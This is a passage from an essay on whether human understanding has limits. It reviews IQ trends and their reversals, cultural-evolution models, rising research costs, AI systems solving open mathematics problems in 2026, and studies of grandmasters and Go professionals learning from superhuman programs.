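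In one problem, people saw drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and said which did not belong. Rakmat, a thirty-year-old peasant who couldn't read, insisted that all four belonged together, since the tools were useless without wood. When the interviewer told him that another man had picked out the three tools, Rakmat replied that the man probably had plenty of firewood. People with just a year or two of school usually sorted things by category. Shown a glass, a saucepan, spectacles and a bottle, they left out the saucepan because the other three were made of glass.

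Luria's team also told people that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. They then asked what colour the bears are there. A 37-year-old villager said he had seen a black bear and no others, and that "we don't talk about what we haven't seen". Pressed further, he said only someone who had been there could answer. Luria found that people like him reasoned very well about things they knew, but concluded that they had not learned to reason from statements they had to take on trust.

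IQ tests constantly require people to do what this villager refused to do, which is to accept made-up rules and work out what follows, although nothing in their lives depends on the answer. Flynn told a similar story about his father, who was born in 1885. When his sons asked how he would feel if he woke up one morning with black skin, he dismissed the question as stupid because nobody had ever woken up that way.

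### Could they not, or would they not?

Luria may have mistaken unwillingness for inability. The villager added that if a man of sixty or eighty had seen a white bear and told people about it, he could be believed. That is hypothetical reasoning, and a sensible rule about whom to trust. A young Uzbek who was listening answered at once that the bears must be white. The villagers also had reason to be careful about vouching for things they had not seen, because their questioners were associated with a government that was taking over their farms.

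Later fieldwork in Liberia supports this doubt. Joseph Glick and his colleagues asked Kpelle farmers to sort food and tools. The farmers put a knife with an orange because a knife cuts an orange, and said a wise man would do it this way. When an exasperated researcher asked how a fool would do it, they put the food and the tools in separate, neat piles. So they could sort by category but did not see why anyone would want to. Luria's peasants had also called people who sorted by category stupid.

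Sylvia Scribner gave Kpelle villagers logic problems about people they had never met. One man said that he could answer if he knew the person, but he didn't, so he couldn't. Like Luria's villager, he reasoned hypothetically to explain why he would not answer a hypothetical question. In 2005, Maria Dias and colleagues reported that Brazilian adults with little or no schooling reasoned much better from strange premises when the researchers told them to imagine another planet.

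Luria also couldn't tell which change in people's lives mattered. The peasants who had learned to read had also been to school, and many had helped to run a collective farm. Scribner and Michael Cole separated reading from schooling by working with the Vai, another Liberian people, who have their own script and usually learn it from friends or relatives. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), they reported that reading Vai made little general difference to performance on logic problems. People who had been to English-language schools did better, especially at explaining their answers, perhaps because school had given them practice at answering questions to which the teacher already knew the answer.

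Luria also reported that some visual illusions fooled educated people but not people who couldn't read, but a careful test did not support this claim. Researchers in Chennai, India, recruited 161 adults, some of whom couldn't read while others had at least ten years of schooling. They showed participants illusions, such as the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, and control pictures that lacked the misleading parts. They found no good evidence that literacy affected whether people saw the illusions.

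The control pictures matter because someone who is guessing can seem immune to the illusion. A confused person who guesses whether the two lines are equal will say "yes", the correct answer, half the time. They will also do badly on the control pictures, which reveals the guessing. Luria's account leaves out much of his method, and historians in Russia have questioned it. The failure doesn't directly affect the conversations about bears and hatchets, but it is a reason to trust his broader conclusions less.

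This is consistent with Flynn's explanation, which depends on habits rather than fixed abilities. If peasants could reason from invented premises but seldom did, a change in habit could have raised scores quickly.

### Which puzzles later generations solve

Raven's matrices are among the tests with the largest gains. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one missing, and the test-taker chooses the shape that completes the pattern. The test contains no words or facts, so psychologists once considered it free of cultural influence. Fox and Mitchum asked which puzzles later generations had become better at solving.

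They thought the difficulty lay in finding a rule that isn't visible in the pieces. One of their examples, with letters in place of their symbols, looks like this:

ABC is to CAB as DAD is to BB_

The answer is A. The first two groups together contain two of each letter, so the last two groups should as well. This rule is easy to understand, but nothing about the letter A suggests that it is half of a pair. The solver has to stop looking for a fixed meaning for each letter and try different roles for it. By contrast, the solver can complete "AC is to DE as AC is to D_" just by copying.

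Fox and Mitchum graded the rules in 36 Raven's puzzles on three levels, from the lowest, where corresponding parts look alike and sit in the same place, to the highest, where they share only their role. They also counted how many rules each puzzle combined, then compared the results of 2,256 young people in Britain, born around 1940, with those of 1,611 students in four countries, born around 1990.

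The later group did better mainly on puzzles with abstract rules. The partial correlation between a puzzle's level of abstraction and the change in its pass rate was 0.60, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For the number of rules, it was close to zero, at −0.10. If people had improved because they could hold more in mind at once, their gains should have been largest on puzzles that combine several rules, which demand the most working memory.

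The two groups had almost the same overall pass rate, 60% and 63%, so the British group was probably well above average for its time. It consisted of air force recruits, applicants for telephone engineering jobs and trainee teachers. Most of them were men, while most of the later students were women. The results indicate what kind of puzzle the generations differed on, but not how the whole population changed.

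A second experiment examined wrong answers. Some wrong options in Raven's puzzles contain part of the correct shape, so a person who picks one may have found one of the rules and missed another. Fox and Mitchum compared students with people in their seventies and found that the older people had typically worked out more rules than students with the same total score. The same score therefore reflected different performance in the two groups, which is a failure of measurement invariance. Ageing might explain some of this difference, but it can't explain the result of the first experiment, in which both groups were about 20.

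### Falling scores

Norway tested the intelligence of nearly all its young men for military service, and average scores began to fall among those born after 1975. Some researchers feared that less able parents were having more children, causing a genetic decline that better schools and food had hidden for a time. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this explanation by comparing brothers.

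Full brothers have the same two parents, so a younger brother's genes are on average no better or worse than an older one's. If the trend came from which families had more children, it would appear between families but not between brothers. In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019) corrected for several things, including the tendency of younger brothers to score a little lower and a growing number of missing scores, mostly those of men whose brothers had scored poorly. After these corrections, the rise and the fall were the same size within families as between them. The causes must therefore be something that changed between the childhoods of two brothers, though the data do not show what.

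Reversals have occurred in other countries too, including seven in Europe, according to a review cited in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a Danish study. *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (Dworak and colleagues, 2023) examined the scores of nearly 400,000 adults who took tests on a website between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell on several kinds of reasoning but rose on a test of mentally rotating objects. Participants chose to take the tests, so a change in who visited the website might account for some of the trend. *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* notes that Dworak and colleagues also warn against treating higher scores as proof that a generation is smarter in practice.

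The most surprising fall was in Germany, because scores dropped on the kind of reasoning that had risen fastest in the twentieth century. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) compared representative groups of fifteen-year-olds, 19,474 in all, who had 14 minutes to complete 16 sequences of shapes. Scores fell by about 5 points in ten years, with most of the loss by 2018.

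The students took the test on paper in 2012 and on computers in 2018 and 2022, so the largest drop coincided with the change of format. Oberleiter and colleagues found measurement invariance and concluded that the decline was real. Their check is good at detecting questions that became harder relative to the others, but if working on a screen slowed everyone down and made all the questions harder by a similar amount, the result would look much like a loss of ability. Testing one group on both versions in the same year could show whether the change of format explains the drop.

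Oberleiter and colleagues suggest that phones and computers may have replaced activities such as drawing, puzzles and map reading. This explanation is hard to reconcile with all the evidence. Smartphones spread through neighbouring Austria at about the same time, but Andrzejewski and colleagues found gains there between 2005 and 2018 in all the abilities they tested, with the largest in continuing number series. In *No Age of Inattention*, Pietschnig and colleagues (2026) compared Austrian adults tested in 2025 with similar adults tested between 2000 and 2004. The 2025 group was slightly better at picking out what matters, about equally good at ignoring distractions, and may have been somewhat worse at concentrating for long periods.

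### Did general ability change?

The Norwegian armed forces have used the same three-part test, covering shapes, words and arithmetic, since 1954. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) examines whether the rise and fall in its scores reflected changes in g, a general ability behind all three parts. It finds that the increase up to 1993 came mainly from shapes and the later decline mainly from words and arithmetic, and that neither trend looked like a change in g.

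RiotIQ's *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, a summary on a test company's forum, gives likely reasons for the decline. Some of the words on the test have become old-fashioned, and Norwegian schools now spend less time on calculation by hand. A young man in 1993 had learned some things his father hadn't and knew some words his son had never needed, so he was not necessarily brighter than either of them.

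This resembles the student who trained himself to remember 79 digits without improving his memory for letters. Even if whole populations have likewise learned new skills on top of a fixed general ability, as a pessimist might argue, those skills can be very valuable. The g factor describes how scores vary between people who live at the same time, so a skill that everyone acquires can leave it unchanged.

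Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, make a similar point about children. They studied 1,187 twins in and around Louisville, Kentucky, who took up to three versions of the same IQ test between 1957 and 1999, so they could measure the rise both between generations and between versions of the test. Full-scale scores rose by about 3 points a decade, but scores on the test's parts rose unevenly. Coding, in which children quickly match symbols to a key, rose by about 5 points a decade, while vocabulary showed no clear rise. For eight of the eleven parts, the gain did not match the part's loading on g.

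Critics have called such gains "hollow" because they don't follow g. Giangrande and colleagues reply that the damage from iodine deficiency or a head injury doesn't follow g exactly either, and nobody calls that damage hollow. Most of the mismatches they found were modest, and a model with rising general ability described the overall trend fairly well. So the Louisville data are more consistent with a broad improvement than the Norwegian data are.

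*Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, from Pietschnig's group at the University of Vienna, is the widest survey so far, combining more than 3,000 score changes between 1909 and 2025. Annual changes ranged from a loss of 0.11 points to a gain of 0.30, depending on the ability. At those rates, scores would fall 11 points on one ability and rise 30 on another over a century. The changes also varied with countries' inequality, education and access to healthcare. But many of the tests lacked measurement invariance, which limits what anyone can conclude from them about ability.

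Older people's test scores are still rising. Researchers compared 128,610 Europeans, with an average age of 64, who joined a survey at different times between 2005 and 2022. Those who joined later remembered more words from a list of ten and named more animals in a minute. The gains ranged from about 1 to 4 points a decade, but they shrank considerably once the researchers took age and education into account. A person who was 65 in 2022 went to school in the 1960s, when children stayed in school longer than their parents had. The gains may therefore reflect the delayed effect of schools that opened decades ago, even as young people's scores stall.

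### Plateaus and ceilings

The University of Vienna's *Changing intelligence test performance*, a press release about the 2015 analysis, suggests that the factors that raised scores may have peaked. That could explain the slowdown even if people are not reaching a biological limit. In several rich countries, average height rose for about a century and then levelled off, probably because most children were already well fed. Test scores may level off for a similar reason once nearly all children are healthy and stay in school until they are 18.

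But such a plateau depends on the conditions that produced it. If psychologists had tested Luria's villages once a decade from 1700 to 1900, they would probably have found flat scores and might have concluded that the villagers had reached their limit. When schools arrived, a year or two of attendance was enough to change how people answered. Scores that stay flat under today's schools could likewise rise under better ones. A fall within ten years, as in Germany, is much too fast to come from a change in the population's biology.

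Scores can also level off because of the test itself. *Large-Scale Item-Level Analysis of the Figural Matrices Test* (Helland-Riise, Norrøne and Andersson, 2024) found that the Norwegian shapes test measures high scorers poorly. When many people answer nearly every question correctly, further improvement barely shows in the scores. According to RiotIQ, Norwegian scores on the shapes test have stayed level for the past generation, and a shortage of hard questions may be part of the reason.

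The average is also little guide to the abilities of the best minds. Fox and Mitchum cite studies in which the spread of reasoning scores narrowed over time, mainly because there were fewer very low scores. If the lower half of a population gains 20 points and the upper half gains nothing, the average rises by 10, even though the people most likely to discover something new have not improved. Gains among low scorers are good news about how many people can learn difficult ideas, but they are almost no evidence of how difficult an idea the ablest people could grasp.

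Optimists can take some encouragement from the matrices. Psychologists had chosen these puzzles because they seemed to measure raw ability, unaffected by learning, but they were among the tests on which later generations improved most. Part of what looked like a fixed feature of the mind was a habit that spread with modern life. The same could be true of other apparent limits, such as the difficulty people have with five-way interactions.

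IQ tests can't show whether any idea is beyond human understanding. Whoever wrote each question already knew the answer, so even if everyone alive got a perfect score, there might still be things that no human could understand.

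## The growth of knowledge and the rising cost of discovery

If human minds were approaching the limit of what they can understand, discoveries should be getting harder to make, and many economists and sociologists think they are. But researchers learn most of what they know from other people, so the record of discovery mainly measures what groups can do.

### The ratchet

In the 1990s the psychologist Michael Tomasello compared human culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. Somebody invents a crude tool, others copy it, one of them improves it, and the next generation starts from the improved version. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* notes that the result often goes beyond what any one generation could have produced. Anthropologists call this *cumulative culture*.

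Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna call a society that works this way a "collective brain". *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* argues that an innovation needs a particular innovator no more than a thought needs a particular neuron. On this view, big advances usually come from lucky accidents and from combining existing ideas, and rarely from someone reasoning out how a thing works. The unknown Italian who solved a case of the problem of points around 1400 had a good idea, but apparently nobody took it up.

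Tomasello thought that only humans accumulate improvements, but biologists have since found other animals that seem to do it too. In The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*, the anthropologist Eli Elster gives the example of homing pigeons, which learn routes from one another and gradually make them more efficient. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, therefore argue that human culture is special because there is no obvious limit to what it can produce.

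Elster illustrates this with chimpanzees that crack nuts with rocks. They might learn to choose better and better rocks, but they would eventually reach the limit of what a fist can swing. Tying the rock to a stick gets past that limit, and handles also turn out to be useful for cutting and throwing. In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex (2022) similarly distinguishes improving a tool that relies on familiar effects from finding new effects to exploit, such as leverage.

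In the ASU News article *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Thomas Morgan says that animal cultures run into constraints and stop developing, while human culture "never has to stop". It hasn't stopped so far, but people have been writing for only about five thousand years, while leafcutter ants have been passing on their fungus gardens for millions. Elster says that researchers don't yet know whether open-endedness has limits. Even if a culture improved forever, its members' understanding might not keep up, if they could improve things without understanding them.

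### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested whether people can do this. They recruited 140 people through French universities and gave each five attempts to get a wheel down a sloping one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, and participants could slide a weight along each one. They worked in chains of five, and everyone after the first person saw the previous person's last two arrangements of the weights and their results.

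The wheel travels faster when its weights are close to the hub, which makes it easier to spin, and an off-centre arrangement can give it a better start. In the chains that passed on only arrangements and results, the average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154.

After their attempts, participants looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would win. The average score was 4.60 in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth, so participants understood the wheels no better even though the wheels had become much faster.

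Participants in another 14 chains could also write down a theory for the next person. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Only six of the 56 people who inherited a theory received one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other. Someone who has read that the weights belong near the hub will mostly build balanced wheels, so they will seldom see what an unbalanced one does.

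So a group can gain ability without its members gaining understanding, although this result is disputed. François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment in 2021 and found that understanding increased as the wheel improved. The participants also had only five attempts each and no teacher. They could probably have learned both factors from a physics teacher in an afternoon. Still, the experiment suggests that a society's technology is a poor guide to what its members understand.

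### How the cost of learning could create a ceiling

In 2004 Henrich published a simple model of how each generation relearns its culture. Each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most fall short, typically by an amount α. Luck spreads the results out by an amount β, so a few learners do better than the person they copied. The change in average skill *z* from one generation to the next is then

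Δ*z* = β(0.577 + ln *N*) − α.

The natural logarithm of the population, ln *N*, appears because a larger group is more likely to include someone who gets very lucky. If Δ*z* is positive, skill keeps growing. If the population is too small, Δ*z* is negative and people lose skills. Henrich thought this had happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from the Australian mainland, though some archaeologists disagree.

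Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, changed one assumption. He made the shortfall grow in proportion to how much there is to learn, so that α becomes *az*, where *a* measures how hard learning is. Growth then stops when the two terms are equal, which happens at

*z* = β(0.577 + ln *N*) / *a*.

Suppose β is 1 and *a* is 0.1. A population of 1,000 would stop at a skill level of about 75, and a population of a million at about 144. If the 1,000 people found learning half as hard, they would reach about 150, so in this model making knowledge twice as easy to learn raises skill slightly more than having a thousand times as many people.

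Mesoudi's model has a ceiling because he assumed that learning gets steadily harder as knowledge grows. He offers some support from mathematics, which British students learn in roughly the order that people discovered it, with counting at five to seven, algebra at 11 to 14 and calculus at 16 to 18. Most mathematics students do spend years on old results before they reach current research, but Mesoudi overstates this when he says that even master's students learn nothing discovered after about 1900. Many undergraduates learn Turing's 1936 results about computers.

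People also make knowledge easier to learn. Calculus, for example, simplified Archimedes's result about parabolas. If people simplify old ideas as fast as they add new ones, the limit on what they can understand keeps rising.

### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones uses the term "burden of knowledge" for the growing amount that researchers have to learn. He reasoned that inventors could respond by studying for longer, specialising, or working in teams, and in a 2009 study of American patents he found all three. The average age at first invention rose by about 0.6 years per decade, inventors became less likely to switch fields, and teams grew by about 17% per decade.

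Mesoudi also summarises Jones's study of great scientists and inventors. The age at which they were most likely to make a major advance rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000. Nearly all of the change came at the start of careers, while the decline after 40 looked the same in both years. Nobel winners also finished their doctorates four years later on average. We would expect these results if people were spending longer in training. If problems were instead simply becoming too hard for human minds, it is not clear why the young would be affected most.

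However, researchers may also start later because universities have added more stages to an academic career. Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis tested the burden of knowledge more directly by studying the collapse of the Soviet Union, which suddenly gave mathematicians elsewhere access to decades of Soviet work. That work was much stronger in some branches of mathematics than in others, and teams then grew about 8% more in the branches where it had been strong. The effect is small, but changes in universities can't easily explain it, because they would have affected all branches alike.

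The burden can also shrink. Jones and Bruce Weinberg found in 2011 that the share of Nobel-winning physics done by people aged 30 or younger peaked at about 31% in 1923, when physicists were replacing the old theory of the atom with quantum mechanics. Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he made his breakthrough in 1925. A young physicist could catch up quickly because much of what older colleagues knew no longer helped. By 2000, people that young did almost none of the Nobel-winning work in physics.

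### More researchers for the same growth

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the cost of progress in a 2020 paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They defined research productivity as

growth rate / number of researchers,

and estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on research by the wages of highly educated workers. Computer chips are their best-known example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had slowed, so productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. At the rate they found, the United States would have to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth steady.

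Estimates of researchers' productivity depend on whether progress is measured in percentages or absolute amounts. Doubling the transistor count of an early chip from 1971 meant adding about 2,300 transistors, while doubling that of a chip with 10 billion means adding 10 billion, over four million times as many. The later doubling took eighteen times as many researchers, so by the absolute count each achieved about 240,000 times as much as their predecessors. Economists have good reasons to prefer percentages, because they want to explain growth in living standards, but neither measure shows how hard it was to come up with the ideas.

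Two studies from 2025 give reasons to doubt that ideas are the problem. Teresa Fort and colleagues matched American firms to their patents over 46 years. They found that patents per researcher had risen and that the link between patents and growth was fairly stable, while growth unrelated to patents had declined. Yoshiki Ando, James Bessen and Xiupeng Wang reported that research by American manufacturers became much better at raising productivity between 1976 and 2018. They think the gains now fade faster because rivals' inventions make them obsolete.

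Mesoudi cites earlier work which found that patents per researcher fell during the late twentieth century. Patents are an imperfect measure of new ideas, since their number also depends on the law and on how willing companies are to sue one another. Economic growth now seems to take more research than it used to, but it is much less certain that each new idea does.

### Whether papers are becoming less disruptive

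In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure how much new work changes a field, using 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They called a paper disruptive if later authors cited it and stopped citing the work it was built on. In their index, each later paper counts as

- +1 if it cites the paper but none of the paper's references,
- −1 if it cites the paper and at least one of its references,
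- 0 if it cites only the references.

The index is the average of these numbers. If five later papers cite only the original, two cite both the original and its references, and three cite only its references, the index is (5 − 2)/10 = 0.3. The average for papers, measured five years after publication, fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same, so their share fell mainly because researchers were publishing many more papers.

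In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues found a serious problem with the score. When a database lists no references for a paper, later citations of those references can't be counted, so the paper gets the highest possible score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. A plotting mistake had hidden these records in some of the original charts. Most of the papers did have references that the database had left out, and these omissions were more common for older papers.

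A small number of faulty records can have a large effect. Suppose real disruptiveness never changed and was always 0.05. If 30% of the old records and 3% of the recent ones lacked references, the averages would be

0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.335 and 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 0.05 ≈ 0.079,

an apparent fall of about 76%. Holst and colleagues attributed the reported decline to such records.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains when they exclude papers without references. But Alexander Petersen and colleagues have pointed out that longer reference lists also bias the index. As lists grow, a later paper is more likely to share at least one reference with the paper being measured, which lowers the index even if science hasn't changed. There may well be a real decline, but the 90% figure is unreliable.

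### Three explanations for slower progress

Progress might slow because people made the easiest discoveries first. Isaac Newton could split sunlight with a prism in a darkened room, while the physicists who discovered the Higgs boson needed a collider in a 27-kilometre tunnel. Max Planck expected something like this, and Boudry and colleagues quote his remark that "with every advance" the difficulty of the task increases. If so, any mind, including a machine, would face the same increasing difficulty, and a better instrument should produce a burst of easy discoveries.

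Progress might also slow because training takes longer. Mesoudi cites the historian Derek Price's finding that the number of scientific papers doubles every 10 to 15 years. If it doubles every 12 years, someone who could read everything in their field in the first year of a 36-year career could read only an eighth of it in the last year. If longer training is slowing progress, better textbooks should speed it up, and young people should make many of the discoveries in new fields, where there is little to read, as they did in quantum physics. People should also have missed many discoveries that combine ideas from distant fields, since few have time to learn two fields.

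Alternatively, people might be reaching the limits of their minds. If so, well-trained researchers with plenty of time would keep failing at certain problems, and more years or colleagues wouldn't help much.

The figures on inventors, growth and citations can't show whether there is a limit of this kind, because they cover only human researchers, with no other kind of mind for comparison. The figures fit the first two explanations at least as well, and the data on age and teams favour longer training as the explanation. In 2026, however, mathematicians gained something to compare themselves with.

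### The mathematics of 2026

In 2025, AI systems had barely reached the level of the best high-school mathematicians, but a year later they were solving some of the best-known problems in the subject. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's AI.

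The earlier record for a single year was four. From 1992 to 2025, mathematicians resolved fewer than one of these problems a year on average. Thirty-two in six months is a rate of 64 a year, at least 68 times the 1992–2025 average.

The largest batch of results came on 6 October, when OpenAI released work on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI put the cost of finding all the solutions to an earlier set of ten problems at about $2,000 (according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*), which would pay a mathematician for perhaps a week.

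The October batch also covered 90 of the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). That figure deserves less weight than djbinder's count, because the list comes from language models' judgments of problems compared in pairs. Counting mentions in papers is also imperfect, since a problem can be famous without being deep, but it does reflect what mathematicians chose to write about.

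Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples, which suggests that the machines did not succeed mainly by searching through huge numbers of cases, a method that would involve few new ideas. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples accounted for a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

Some of the solutions relied on already published ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work in another. OpenAI's model used the trick and both papers in what Sauer calls "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The people working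 on those problems may not have known the trick, and those who did had not applied it there. This is only one case, but it is what we would expect from the burden of knowledge.

Mathematicians were struggling to keep track of their own results. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports on a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century. Between January 2024 and August 2025, the site changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved". Some had been solved years earlier, and their status changed only because someone had rediscovered or checked the solution.

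All this suggests that discovery was held back by how fast researchers can read, how many approaches they have time to try, and how many researchers there are. A few thousand specialists had divided their working lives among a very large number of problems. Machines could try each problem many times and draw on far more of the literature.

The wave of machine proofs is no evidence that people were incapable of solving these problems. People had been slowly resolving problems from the same list for decades. At that pace, another 32 would have taken more than 34 years, and perhaps much longer, because they had probably solved the easier ones first, though some might have stayed open forever.

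If an AI solves a problem first, that doesn't show that people can't follow the solution. Whether they can depends on the proofs themselves. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they could use them "to do all sorts of new things".

Mathematics may also be unusually easy to speed up, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. A new drug still needs trials on patients, which can take years however quickly someone thought of it. So a machine that made mathematicians' discoveries 68 times as fast might do much less for the fields in which Bloom and colleagues found rising costs.

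AI models' failures could help distinguish between the explanations. OpenAI's model got no result on about nine in ten of the problems it attempted. If djbinder's remaining 68 problems continued to be solved at the same rate, none would be left after about 13 months. If progress on them slows sharply instead, the easy problems are running out for machines as well as people. Newer models would complicate the comparison, so a fair test would be to give one model the same amount of computing for every problem and check whether it does worse on the problems that people had worked on the longest.

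## Experiments in which people learn from stronger machines

Machines overtook the best chess and Go players years before they began solving famous mathematical problems, so researchers have had longer to study what people learn from them in games. Games also make unusually good tests because it is clear which player is stronger and researchers can score every move a learner makes. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reports that no human Go player has had a rating above 3,900, while the program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the standard formula, a person rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

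### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a chess program that Google DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, without any human games. It combines a neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside it for ideas that people did not have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They worked in five steps:

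1. They took two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and picked out positions where the two disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that the program had learned late in its training.
2. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that its search had considered and rejected.
3. They looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. Each such pattern was a candidate concept.
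4. They tested whether the concept was teachable. They found other positions that fitted the pattern and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero, which at first agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of them. They then checked whether it did better on positions it had not seen.
5. They tested whether the concept was new, by checking that patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games.

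To illustrate the third step, suppose the network represented a position as a list of three numbers instead of thousands, and the chosen line gave (2, 1, 5) while the rejected line gave (2, 4, 3). The weights (0, 0, 1) are a candidate because they pick out the third number, which is higher on the chosen line (5 against 3). But the weights (0, −1, 0) also work, since they give −1 for the chosen line and −4 for the rejected one. Schut and colleagues therefore compared each chosen line with several rejected ones, and preferred weights that were mostly zero.

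Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave the grandmasters names for the concepts or explained the concepts in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
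| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%).

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, tempting Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and then moves it to e3. The detour seems to do nothing but move Black's pawn, but it allows White to give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. White then stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn had not moved, White would be lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards, perhaps by learning to see the pattern as a single chunk. Schut and colleagues could explain each puzzle but had trouble saying exactly what the puzzles had in common.

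All four grandmasters went through the same three stages, so the study had no control group. This matters because the score counts how often a player chose AlphaZero's move, so a grandmaster who had merely learned to look for strange moves would also score higher. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think players at this level are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for moves that aren't obvious. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared it with a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but a similar comparison for the grandmasters would have needed more players of that level.

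The improvement is also much less certain than the published statistics suggest. The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts as one observation, results that varied this much imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is still probably more than luck.

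### What the filters removed

The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that AlphaZero's extra knowledge was "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The study can't support such a general claim, because before the grandmasters saw any puzzles, Schut and colleagues had discarded every concept that failed the teachability test.

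Many of the discarded candidates were probably uninteresting. Some would have been ideas already present in earlier versions of AlphaZero, and others would have applied to only one position. The paper doesn't report how many, if any, were good ideas that proved hard to teach.

However, the filter tested whether a concept was teachable to another version of AlphaZero, not to a person. An idea that is easy for a neural network but hard for people would have passed. The five concepts on which the grandmasters didn't improve might include some ideas of this kind, or four puzzles may have been too few to learn from. More lessons on those five concepts would help show which explanation is right.

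In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and patterns inside AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that an AI's thoughts are not built from the concepts we use, at least in chess, where humans and machines share the same rules and goal.

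### Seventy years of professional Go

Go provides evidence from far more people. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, and what that chance would have been had the player made the program's move instead. If the program's move gives a 55% chance and the player's gives 52%, the player has lost three percentage points. They counted a move as novel if no one had played it in the same situation in earlier recorded games.

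The quality of professional Go players' decisions changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Novel moves became more common and more closely associated with good decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI prompted players to give up traditional strategies and explore. Professionals said similar things at the time. The world champion Zhou Ruiyang told DeepMind (2017) that players now felt freer and that "no move is impossible to play anymore".

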